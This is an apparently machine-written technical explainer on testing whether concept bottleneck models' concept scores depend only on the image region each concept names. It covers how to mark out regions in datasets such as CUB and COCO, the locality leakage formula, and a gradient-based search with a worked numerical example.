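# Testing whether concept-based explanations withstand input changes outside a concept's region

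## Concept-based models and why a concept's region matters

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that explains its predictions through concepts people have names for. Given a photograph of a bird, it outputs a species and scores for attributes such as "white tail" or "black wing", which serve as the reasons for its prediction. If the "white tail" score drops sharply when someone repaints the branches or the bird's head without changing any pixel of the tail, readers are wrong to take that score as information about the tail.

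The 2023 workshop paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) proposed a direct test for this failure. The test holds fixed the concept's local region, which is the part of the image that settles whether the concept is present, and searches for the change anywhere else that moves the concept's score the most. If the score moves a lot, it depends on something other than what the concept's name suggests.

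### The concept bottleneck model

Most of this testing concerns the concept bottleneck model (CBM). The idea of predicting attributes first and then the label goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and identify animals. Neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels later became more accurate than this approach. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by showing how to convert almost any such network into a CBM. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty when a neuron gets its concept wrong.

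The concept predictor, g, turns the pixels of a photograph, x, into a probability for each concept. The probability of concept j is g(x)_j, for example 0.96 for "white tail" and 0.03 for "red crown". Each probability starts as a logit, an unbounded score that the sigmoid function maps to the range from 0 to 1. The label predictor, f, receives only the concept probabilities and outputs the species, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Some versions give f the logits instead. Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network for g and a single linear layer for f, which lets a reader see how heavily each concept counts towards each species. The explanation of the prediction is the list of concept probabilities, g(x).

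A user can also overwrite an entry in the list. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" in a knee X-ray is an artefact can set that concept to absent and get a revised diagnosis. These benefits come with little loss of accuracy. On bird photographs, the best CBM in the 2020 paper named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and only about 3% of its concept predictions were wrong. The design has since become popular. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of these papers deal with images alone.

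Developers can train the two parts separately or together. In independent training they fit g to images with concept labels, and fit f to the true concept labels and the species, so that f meets the output of g only once both are finished. In joint training they fit both at once, minimising a single sum:

error of f(g(x)) on the label + λ × error of g(x) on the concepts

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. When it is small, the concept scores can shift towards whatever helps predict the label, and Koh and colleagues set it at only 0.01 for birds. Sequential training is a compromise that fits g first and then fits f to the outputs of g. Joint training gave the lowest error on species, compared with 24.0% for independent training, partly because an independently trained f learns from perfect concepts and then has to work with imperfect ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept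 Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch. Independent training is useful for studying regions because the concept predictor never receives any signal from the label, so if it still uses the wrong pixels, training on the label cannot be the reason.

The experiments also include several later designs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) represents each concept with two vectors, one for its presence and one for its absence, instead of the single number used in a plain CBM. The label predictor receives a blend of the two vectors, weighted by the concept's probability, and so has much more information about each concept.

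Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept as a distribution over possible values and so give it an uncertainty. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that, on bird and animal photographs, this uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of the picture.

Label-free CBMs, introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues in the same year, don't need people to label concepts. A language model generates a list of concepts, and a vision-language model, which is trained to match images with text, scores each image against the list.

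All of these build the concepts into the model, whereas concept activation vectors are a tool for analysing a network after training. The analyst finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, then measures how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. However, the network may not have learned the concept. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict bird attributes from an ordinary network, about 9% of the predictions were wrong, roughly three times the rate of a CBM. In a CBM, the label depends on the image only through the concept scores, but this structure doesn't show what produced the scores.

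### The images in the tests

For their cleanest experiments, Raman and colleagues drew their own images. Each image contains one, two or four objects that the concepts describe. Each of these objects is a square or a triangle in its own fixed part of the picture, and a concept is a statement such as "there is a square in the top right corner". The shapes are independent, so one object's shape can't be used to predict another's. The one-object version has a second shape on the right that no concept refers to, so the right half of the picture carries no information about the concepts. Every image has the same label because the experiment tests only the concept predictor.

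The standard set of real photographs is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), with 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Koh and colleagues selected 112 yes-or-no attributes from it, and later work has kept their selection. The attributes fall into 28 groups, mostly by body part, such as a group for wing colours. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The other photographic set, COCO (Common Objects in Context), shows everyday scenes with a box drawn round each object.

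### What accuracy leaves open

A concept-based explanation assumes that the model predicts "white tail" from the tail. High concept accuracy is weak evidence for this, as the CUB labels show. After the majority vote, all training photographs of a species share the same 112 labels, even those in which a branch hides the tail. A concept predictor could therefore recognise the species by its head, return that species' attributes, and get every concept right without using any tail pixels.

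Koh and colleagues were aware of the general problem. They wrote that a model's concepts match the true ones if it has perfect accuracy "across all possible inputs", and added in a footnote that a skewed validation set can reward a model for learning spurious correlations. A validation set of bird photographs contains only the colour combinations found in nature. If white tails nearly always come with pale bellies, more such photographs cannot reliably distinguish a predictor that uses the tail from one that uses the belly. Distinguishing them requires changing one feature while keeping the other the same.

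### How the doubt arose

The first evidence that CBMs might predict concepts from the wrong parts of an image came from saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel influences a given output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, computed these maps for individual concepts in CBMs trained on CUB. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient of the output along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real one. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. None of the saliency methods they tried picked out the leg for "leg color", and the maps for "bill shape" also fell largely outside the bill. The additional maps in their appendix came from training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly, so the models seemed to be using the wrong parts of the image even when their predictions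 were right. Independently trained models showed the same pattern as jointly trained ones.

This evidence is only suggestive. It consists of example pictures, without a count of how much of the saliency fell outside the named part across the data set, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be ill-suited to CBMs. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) strengthened the case somewhat in a follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one jointly trained model had similar saliency maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill, which would be unlikely if the model had examined three different parts of the bird. They also found that a model could predict a bird part that was not visible.

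*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby et al., 2024), a later paper from the same group, points out that the choice of data might be responsible for these results. When labels are constant within a species, a model has little need to use the tail, so it would be premature to conclude that CBMs in general cannot learn the right features. The objection is a good one, and the squares and triangles are useful partly because they address it. Each of their concepts varies from image to image and cannot be predicted from its neighbours.

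Raman and colleagues started from the finding of Margeloiu's group but replaced the saliency map with an experiment, in which they changed the pixels outside the concept's region and ran the model again. A saliency map estimates which pixels matter, and different methods produce different estimates. The experiment's result does not depend on any theory of attribution.

The terms in their work changed across versions. The 2023 paper, for the workshop "XAI in Action" at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, distinguished two properties. "Spatial locality" meant that a concept's score should depend only on the pixels in its region. "Semantic locality" meant that the score should not depend on unrelated concepts. The team tested semantic locality by training models on 20 of the 288 possible combinations of attributes in a set of simple drawings, then evaluating them on all 288. A revision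 of August 2024, retitled *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, framed the question as whether concept predictors are faithful to the concepts they represent. The journal version (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2025. It replaces the earlier pair with three measures: the worst-case search, the masking of regions, and a comparison between real inputs. It also adds a theoretical argument about correlated concepts.

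### Two neighbouring faults

The team calls the result of its worst-case search "locality leakage", which is easily confused with an older term, "concept leakage". The 2021 paper by Margeloiu's group contains evidence of both faults. Besides drawing saliency maps, the group trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one concept at a time. A label predictor given the true value of a single concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 on the severity grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs restricted to the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so the concept score must have carried information about severity that the concept itself does not contain.

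This is called concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage is present when the predicted concepts reveal more about the label, or about each other, than the true concepts do. The paper's medical example is a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under the microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated but have separate clinical definitions, so a grade score that also encodes stage would mislead a doctor who read it as grade alone.

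Concept leakage therefore concerns what information a score passes to the label predictor, while locality concerns which pixels the score came from. A model can have either fault without the other. A "white tail" score computed only from tail pixels has perfect locality, but it might still leak by encoding the tail's shape, which helps to identify the species. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists among the proposed remedies for leakage training the concept and label predictors separately and passing the label predictor only yes-or-no concepts. Parisini and colleagues regard a model that does both as free of leakage by definition, but it may still predict "white tail" from pixels of the head.

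Experiments support this. When Raman and colleagues switched their seven-layer concept predictors from joint to independent training, locality leakage stayed at 1, the highest possible value, in every run. In the journal version, they also applied two existing scores for impurities in concept predictions to models of different depths. They found essentially no impurity at any depth with either score, although locality leakage differed greatly between the three-layer and seven-layer models. This comparison deserves less weight than the independent-training result, which uses neither score, because Parisini and colleagues found one score to be very noisy and the other to be a doubtful measure of leakage.

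Spurious correlation is a broader notion. A model relies on a spurious correlation when it uses a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer right. One well-known classifier, for example, told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such correlations are probably one reason concept predictors use pixels outside the region, and probably an important one in bird photographs. They cannot be the only reason, because locality leakage also occurs in the images of squares and triangles, which the team designed to exclude these correlations. Some spurious correlations also don't violate locality. If the photographs of white-tailed birds all had glare on the tail, a predictor that had learned to detect the glare would pass the test.

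## Marking out a concept's region

A tester has to decide which pixels a concept's region contains before searching for damaging changes outside it. This decision determines what counts as a fault, and it is harder than the "white tail" example makes it look.

### The definition

Suppose an image x has m features, numbered 1 to m. In a photograph the features are pixels. Raman and colleagues write the local region of concept j in image x as L_j(x), and define it as the minimum set of features that completely predicts whether the concept is present. The August 2024 version of their paper expresses this as an equation:

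H(c_j | x restricted to L_j(x)) = 0

Here c_j is the true value of the concept, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an observer who has seen only some of the pixels assigns probability p to the concept being present, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 only when p is 0 or 1. The equation therefore means that the pixels in the region determine whether the concept is present. The 2023 version described the region in words as the smallest set of features that an oracle would need. For the concept "red tail colour", the region is all the pixels of the tail.

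The region differs from image to image because the tail is in a different place in each photograph. It does not depend on the model, so a tester can and should mark it out before looking at any scores. The definition also applies outside images. In biological data, the local region of a concept might be a group of interacting genes.

The set has to be minimal because the whole image always satisfies the equation if the concept is visible at all. Read literally, though, the definition can make the region too small. A few red pixels in the middle of a tail may be enough to show that the tail is red, and then the rest of the tail would lie outside the region. Raman and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since their own example includes the entire tail.

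A more serious difficulty is that entropy depends on which images are considered. CUB's training labels are the same for a whole species, so a bird's head satisfies the equation for "white tail" as well as the tail does if the head identifies the species. The equation singles out the tail only if some of the images break this correlation, such as images of repainted birds. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) makes this kind of dependence explicit for explanations of a classifier's output. The definition it uses requires the chosen features to be sufficient for the output in every situation in a stated set, and restricting the set can change the explanation. For a concept's region, the set should include every image in which a person could judge the concept, even if nobody is likely to take such a photograph.

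### Drawing the region in practice

The images of squares and triangles need no annotation, because each object's fixed place serves as its region. This avoids annotators' mistakes, but the images are very simple. FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, is a compromise. Its 50 invented species combine 26 variants of beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and the drawing program can output the exact outline of each part. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these outlines as regions, along with hand-made annotations for five other datasets.

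In CUB, annotators marked the centres of 15 body parts and noted whether each was visible, but they did not trace outlines. Raman and colleagues therefore draw a disc around the centre of the part, with a radius ε of 0.3 times the side of the image. They then keep only the pixels that are nearer to this part than to any other. If t is the centre of the part and t′ the centre of another part, a pixel p belongs to the region when

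‖p − t‖ ≤ ε, and ‖p − t‖ ≤ ‖p − t′‖ for every other part.

Without the second condition, the region would be a full disc, which at this radius covers 28% of a square image. The 2023 version of the paper compared the full and trimmed discs on the crown, the top of the bird's head. The trimmed disc covered only the crown, while the full disc also covered parts of the neck and the feathers. Concepts about the same part, such as the colour and the shape of the beak, share a region.

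This method takes little work because the part centres already exist for the whole dataset. However, a disc fits a wing or a long tail poorly, and every part gets the same radius. For training, Yan and colleagues instead draw squares whose width depends on the part, from 0.12 of the bird's longer side for an eye to 0.32 for a wing. In an image 224 pixels wide, with a bird 200 pixels long, the squares are 24 and 64 pixels wide. The disc would be 134 pixels across for either part before trimming.

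Researchers also disagree about which parts a concept covers. Yan and colleagues assign the colour of the "underparts" to the belly, breast and throat. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the belly and breast only. Under the first assignment, the test could not change the throat, because the throat is inside the concept's region. Under the second it could, and it would report a fault if the change lowered the score for white underparts.

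For COCO, where the concepts are objects such as forks and broccoli, Raman and colleagues use the dataset's bounding boxes. Boxes are quick to draw and easy to check, but they also include some of the object's surroundings. The box around a fork lying diagonally on a table contains mostly table and perhaps plate, so a model that detected forks by the plates next to them might pass the test.

A segmentation mask avoids most of this by marking every pixel that belongs to the object or part. Several datasets of objects and faces have such masks, but they take a lot of work to make. They can also fit too tightly, particularly for concepts about shape. People see the outline of a white tail by its contrast with the background. If the search turned everything outside the mask white, the tail's pixels would be unchanged, but nobody could see its shape. A margin of a few pixels around the mask would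 help.

Some other tests of concept predictors need much less precise annotation. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) finds the area of the image that a concept prediction seems to come from and checks whether the annotated part lies inside it, so a single point is enough to mark the part. In Yan and colleagues' version, the area is a 90 by 90 pixel window in a 224 by 224 image, or 16% of the image. A test that holds the region fixed and changes everything else requires deciding whether each pixel belongs to the region, so errors in the boundary directly affect the result.

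### Several regions that would each be enough

Stripes cover a zebra's neck, flank and legs, and any one of these areas is enough to show that the animal is striped. The definition doesn't specify which of them is the region. Suppose the tester chooses the flank, and the search then changes the neck and legs to plain brown. The zebra still has stripes on its flank, but a concept predictor that relied on the neck now gives a lower score. This counts as a fault in the test, even though the predictor was using real stripes.

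Minimality also fails to single out one set of patches for ordinary image classifiers. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided 50,000 photographs into 49 patches each and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a network's confidence when the rest of the picture was blanked out or blurred. They report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph that share no patches. That average may be too high, because a breakdown in the same paper gives only one such set for 79% of photographs, which implies an average nearer 1.2. Some photographs still clearly have several sets, and both *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) start from the same observation. All three papers deal with what is sufficient for a network's output, which may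 include irrelevant cues, rather than with what makes a concept true.

The usual remedy is to include everything that shows the concept. Yan and colleagues combine all the annotated instances of a concept in an image, so in one of their datasets both eyes form a single "eye" region. This region is no longer a minimal set, but it makes the test fairer because a model may reasonably rely on either eye. This approach requires annotators to find every instance. If they boxed the bowl on the table but missed one on the shelf, a predictor that relied on the second bowl would fail the test unfairly.

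### Absent objects

When a photograph of a kitchen contains no bowl, an observer has to check everywhere a bowl could fit to be certain of that, so the smallest set of pixels needed to confirm it is close to the whole image. If the tester marks only a patch of the table as the region, the search can add a bowl outside it, on the shelf. The "bowl" score should then rise, but the test would count this correct response as a fault.

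Explanations of medical classifiers face a similar problem with scans that show no tumour. Chockler and Halpern list this among the cases that had been difficult for other approaches, and argue that their definition can handle it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that masking parts of a scan to find the tumour helps little when there isn't one. It proposes constructing a very similar scan that the classifier would label differently.

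Some absent concepts still have a clear region. If a bird has a brown tail, the region for "white tail" is the tail, just as it would be if the tail were white. In the images of squares and triangles, a place without a square always contains a triangle, so the region is clear there too. The region is unclear when the absent concept is that an object exists somewhere in the picture. The simplest solution for these concepts is to test only photographs that contain the object, provided the box or mask covers every instance. Painting outside the box or mask then can't remove the object, so a fall in the score is a genuine fault.

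Testers should also not assume that a concept is absent just because it isn't annotated. In PACO-LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects and their parts, annotators confirmed only some absences, and Yan and colleagues class the other unannotated parts as unobserved.

### Hidden parts

When a branch covers a bird's tail, no visible pixels directly show the tail's colour, so the intended region does not exist. The colour has to be inferred from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this for CUB, where predicting the colour of a hidden tail means using something like the colour of the chest. A search that repaints the chest will then change the prediction, but this tells the tester little about what the model does when the tail is visible.

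The labels add to the problem. Most CBMs learn from species-wide labels, which Saralajew and colleagues found agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Hidden parts are one reason for the disagreements, especially for wings and tails, but apparently not the main one. In 64–65% of the disagreements, the annotator had recorded a concept that the species label marks as absent, for example because males and females look different. In the rest, roughly 6% of all pairs, the species label marks a concept as present that the annotator did not record. The original annotations also contain mistakes, such as tail concepts marked as present in a photograph that shows only the head.

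A tester can leave out most of these cases by using CUB's visibility flag for each part and its certainty score for each attribute, which runs from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). For a test of where concept scores peak, Saralajew and colleagues kept only pairs in which the part was visible, the certainty was at least 3, and the concept was present and predicted. About 68,000 pairs remained for the model trained on species-wide labels. The same filter would suit a test of outside-region changes, except that the tester should drop the requirement that the concept be predicted, because a wrong prediction can also depend on the wrong pixels. Cropping can also hide a part, so the tester should check visibility in the image that the model receives.

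### Light, scale and comparison

A white tail at sunset can have the same pixel values as an orange tail at noon. An observer tells them apart by the light on the rest of the scene. If the search changes the surroundings from sunset to noon but leaves the tail's pixels unchanged, "orange" may become the right answer, and a change in the predictor's score is then not an error.

Other concepts involve a comparison. CUB describes the length of a bird's bill relative to its head, so a change to the head can make a bill "longer than the head" without any change to the bill. Saralajew and colleagues assign all bill concepts to the beak alone. This is reasonable for bill colour, but the region for bill length should include the head.

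Raman and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that a model may use relevant context. This seems right, but they give no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and a tester could excuse almost any model by enlarging the region after seeing the result. The tester therefore has to decide before running the test, and can either add the necessary context to the region or restrict the changes, for example by keeping the scene's lighting constant. If neither is possible, the concept is poorly suited to the test.

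### Regions that are too small or too large

Suppose a white tail is 60 pixels long and the region covers only the 40 nearest the body. The search can paint the last 20 pixels black. A predictor that relies only on the tail may then give "white tail" a lower probability, and the test will wrongly flag it. If the region instead extends 30 pixels into the belly, the search cannot change those pixels, so a predictor that takes the tail's colour from them will pass.

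Saralajew and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how small a region can be. They trained models that compute each concept score from a single square patch of the image. Concept accuracy was 95.8% for a standard network that can use the whole image, compared with 90.4% for patches 33 pixels wide, 84.0% for 17 pixels and 76.2% for 9 pixels. They attribute the losses with very small patches to concepts about shape, pattern and colour across several parts, which don't fit in such patches. However, the models learned from species-wide labels, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the patches excluding features that identify the species. The figures therefore cannot establish how large any particular concept's region should be.

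The right boundary is often uncertain, so it makes sense to run the test with both a tight region and a generous one. If the score still changes when the generous region is held fixed, the boundary is unlikely to be the cause. If the score stays the same when only the tight region is held fixed, the model has passed the harder version of the test.

### Whole-image concepts

For some concepts, every pixel is relevant. Raman and colleagues note that a model satisfies locality by default on these concepts, because no pixels lie outside the region. The test is uninformative in such cases, since any predictor would get a perfect result, even one that guessed at random.

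In CUB, the clearest examples of concepts without a region are the bird's overall size, shape and primary colour. Neither Saralajew's team nor Yan's gives them one. Yan's team assigns regions to only 278 of the 312 original attributes, and to none of "bald", "blurry" and "young" in a dataset of faces. Such concepts should also stay out of the average. Including all 312 attributes and counting the 34 without a region as zero would make the average about 11% too low.

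### Deciding whether to test a concept

A tester can answer the following questions for each concept and image before running the model:

1. Can a person point to the pixels that settle the concept? If the answer is the whole picture, leave the concept out.
2. Is the object or part visible in the image as the model receives it? If not, leave out that image.
3. Does the region include every instance of the concept, and anything needed for comparison?
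4. Could a change outside the region alter the correct answer, for example by adding a bowl or changing the light? If so, enlarge the region or rule out that change. If neither is practical, don't test the concept on that image.
5. Is the annotation precise enough to draw both a tight and a generous boundary?

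## Defining and running the search for the worst change

After marking out a concept's region, the tester searches for the change outside it that moves the concept's score the most. This requires a formula for the quantity to maximise, a procedure for maximising it, and a rule about which changes to permit. The rule matters most, because the same concept predictor can have a leakage near 0 under one rule and near 1 under another.

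### The formula

Raman and colleagues define the locality leakage of a concept predictor g on an image x as:

(1/k) × Σ_j max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, where x′_a = x_a for every feature a in L_j(x)

Here k is the number of concepts, and Σ_j sums one term per concept. In the term for "white tail", g(x)_j is the model's probability for the original photograph, and g(x′)_j is its probability for an altered copy, x′. The condition on the right requires the copy to keep the original value of every feature in the tail's region, while all other features may take any value. The maximum is the largest difference any such copy can produce, and the vertical bars make a fall count as much as a rise. Dividing the sum by k gives the average over concepts.

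The maximum is taken for each concept before averaging, so each concept gets its own altered copy of the image. The copy that lowers the "white tail" score the most may leave the "black wing" score unchanged. Each concept's region is set from the original image and stays fixed when the search changes other parts of the image.

Leakage is never negative, since x itself is a permitted copy and gives a difference of 0. A concept's original probability p can fall by at most p and rise by at most 1 − p, so its leakage is at most the larger of the two. The limit is 0.96 for a concept with an original probability of 0.96, but only 0.6 for one at 0.6. An average of 1.00 therefore requires a model that was almost certain about every concept and a search that moved the probabilities almost all the way to the opposite extreme.

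An average score of 0.4 doesn't show how many concept predictions changed. Raman and colleagues describe scores of this size as showing that outside changes can alter concept predictions "in at least 40% of cases". That would be right if 40% of the predictions moved between near 0 and near 1 and the rest stayed the same. But the average would also be 0.4 if every probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55, and the model would still predict that every concept is present. A tester should record each concept's result separately and count how many probabilities cross 0.5.

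The formula applies to a single image, so the value for a whole model is an average over several images. In their 2023 experiments, Raman and colleagues, who called the quantity "spatial locality leakage", ran five trials for the input image and trained each model three times from different random starting points.

### The steps of the search

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so trying every possible change is impractical. The search instead uses the gradient, a list showing how fast the score changes as each number increases. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the model's weights, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

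For one concept j and one image x, the search runs as follows:

1. Run the model on x and record the original probability, p = g(x)_j.
2. Choose a direction, upwards or downwards. Set x′ equal to x, or to x plus a small random change outside the region.
3. Compute the gradient of the concept's logit with respect to x′. For a downward search, reverse its sign.
4. Set the gradient to zero at every feature inside the region.
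5. Take a small step by adding η × sign(gradient) to x′. The step size η might be 0.1, and the sign is +1, −1 or 0 for each feature.
6. If any feature has left the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
7. Run the model on the new x′. Save this x′ if |g(x′)_j − p| is the largest difference so far.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 a fixed number of times, such as 100.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 in the other direction. The larger of the two differences is the leakage for this concept and image.

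Random changes would usually move the logit much less than changes chosen using the gradient. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the features, and 10,000 features outside the region each have a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel and the logit typically changes by about 0.01. If each instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the logit, the effects add up and the logit falls by 1.

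Repeating the steps matters because the gradient at x describes only very small changes. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on two features, one relevant and one irrelevant, so that its output at the training points barely responded to slight changes in the irrelevant feature. The boundary between the network's two answers still curved, so larger changes in that feature could alter the answer. A tester who looked only at the gradients at those points would have concluded that the network ignored the feature.

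Searching separately for the largest rise and the largest fall in the score avoids two problems with maximising |g(x′)_j − p| directly. A direct search starts at x, where the difference is 0 and the absolute value has a sharp corner. Common software returns a gradient of zero there, so x′ never moves. A small random change at the start gets the search moving, but possibly in the wrong direction. If p is 0.95 and the random change raises the score, the search may continue upwards and find a rise of at most 0.05, missing a possible fall of up to 0.95.

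Raising and lowering the output can also reveal different faults. Suppose a single-patch model like those of Saralajew and colleagues scores every patch and outputs the highest score. If the highest-scoring patch lies inside the concept's region, no change outside the region can lower the output, but one could still raise it by creating a patch with a higher score. If the output rises, the search may have created something resembling the concept in a new place, so the tester should look at the altered image before calling the result a fault.

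Step 3 uses the logit because it is often easier to maximise using gradients than the probability is. The sigmoid function is nearly flat at both ends, so at a probability of 0.9999, the probability's gradient is about 10,000 times smaller than the logit's. Since a higher logit always means a higher probability, the same x′ maximises both. The tester still records the probability, which the formula uses.

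The computation needed grows with the number of concepts. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With CUB's 112 concepts, two directions per concept and 100 steps per direction, a single photograph needs 22,400 steps. Even concepts that share a region need separate searches, because their scores have different gradients. The images of squares and triangles need much less computation because they have only a few concepts.

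### Restoring the region as a projection

This procedure is a form of projected gradient ascent. After each step, it replaces the current point with the nearest permitted one, which is called a projection. This projection is simple to compute, though others can be hard.

Suppose a step has produced an image u in which some pixels in the tail may have changed. The squared distance from u to another image v is the sum of (u_a − v_a)² over all features a. A permitted v must have the original values inside the region, so those terms are fixed. Outside the region, v can equal u, which makes every remaining term zero. The nearest permitted image is therefore u with the original tail pasted back in.

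Setting the gradient to zero inside the region has the same effect, because the tail's pixels then never change in the first place. In symbols, if M is a mask with 1 for each feature outside the region and 0 for each feature inside it, a step is:

x′ ← x′ + η × M ⊙ sign(gradient)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. The mask must cover all three colour values of each pixel. Pasting the original pixels back after every step is a useful safeguard against programming errors.

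A limit on each pixel's value is easy to enforce, since the search can move each pixel to its nearest permitted value. If the limit is on the total distance from x, the search should first restore the region's original pixel values and then shrink the remaining change to the permitted distance. In the other order, changes inside the region would use up part of the permitted distance before the search discarded them.

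Resizing can break the constraint without anyone noticing. If the search alters the full-size photograph and the software then shrinks it for the network, pixels on either side of the region's edge blend together, so changes made outside the region also affect pixels inside it. The search should work on the image at the size the network receives, with the mask resized in the same way.

Projected gradient methods are standard in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually very slightly, to make a model err. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) searches for the worst change during training and trains the network on the altered inputs. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but their purpose is to measure the influence of features outside a region, whereas an adversarial attack is meant to find two nearly identical inputs with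 different predictions. Sinha and colleagues' attacks on concept scores, for example, may alter the whole image.

### A worked example

A linear predictor with four features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its logit for one concept is:

z = 6x₁ − 3 − 0.5x₃ − 0.3x₄

Only x₁ belongs to the concept's region. The second feature has a weight of zero, so it never affects the output. The original input is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives z = 3 and a probability of p = 0.953.

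The gradient of z is (6, 0, −0.5, −0.3). For a downward search, the tester reverses it to (−6, 0, 0.5, 0.3) and then sets the first entry to zero, leaving (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3). The signs are (0, 0, 1, 1), so a step of 0.1 produces x′ = (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1), and z falls from 3 to 2.92. If the first entry were not set to zero, the same step would also reduce x₁ to 0.9 and lower z by a further 0.6, compared with 0.08 from the two outside features together.

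If the features are pixel values between 0 and 1, x₃ and x₄ reach their limit after ten steps. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, and the probability is 0.900. An upward search finds no increase in the probability, because x₃ and x₄ would have to fall below 0. The leakage for this concept is 0.953 − 0.900, or about 0.05.

With no range limit, the steps continue. After 100 steps, x₃ and x₄ are both 10, so z = 3 − 5 − 3 = −5, the probability is 0.007, and the leakage is 0.946.

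| Permitted values of x₃ and x₄ | Lowest logit | Lowest probability | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the original | 2.92 | 0.949 | 0.004 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.05 |
| Any value, 100 steps of 0.1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.946 |
| Any value, any number of steps | no lower limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.953 |

By ordinary standards this is a good predictor. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047, whereas no combination of valid values for the other features takes it below 0.900. A bad predictor, z = 3 − 6x₃, ignores the region but also starts at 0.953 on the same input. When the search is limited to valid values, leakage is 0.05 for the good predictor and 0.905 for the bad one. When the search is unlimited, leakage is 0.946 for the good predictor and 0.953 for the bad one, so it hardly distinguishes the two.

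### Any real value

Raman and colleagues' published formula places no limit on the values outside the region. They chose this "for ease of evaluation" and acknowledge that it can alter the image drastically. This is one reason they did not use the measure on real photographs, where the search might produce off-distribution inputs (ones unlike anything in the training data).

Without a limit on the size of the change, the measure is almost useless for linear predictors. Suppose a feature outside the region has a nonzero weight w, however small. Moving the feature by a distance t against the sign of w lowers the logit by |w| × t, so the probability approaches 0 as t grows. Moving it the other way takes the probability towards 1. The leakage can therefore get arbitrarily close to the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the original probability, and this is always at least 0.5.

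The size of the weight does not affect this result. If w is 0.001, lowering the logit from 3 to −5 requires a change of 8,000 in a feature whose valid values run from 0 to 1, but the formula allows it. The measure then shows only whether every outside weight is exactly zero, and training on a finite set of images will rarely make them all zero.

Many image networks behave similarly far from the data because their usual building blocks (weighted sums, functions that replace negative values with zero, and operations that pick the largest of several values) combine into a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. A straight line away from x eventually crosses its last crease, after which the logit changes at a constant rate. If that rate is negative in even one direction outside the region, the probability approaches 0 and the leakage approaches p. This leakage mainly reflects the network's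 behaviour on impossible images and is weak evidence of how it processes photographs.

### Valid pixel values

The most natural rule is to allow only values that an image can contain. Every x′ is then a displayable image, and the search tests whether an image with the same tail but different surroundings could get a very different "white tail" score. Other kinds of data have their own limits. For example, a measurement of gene activity might not be able to fall below zero.

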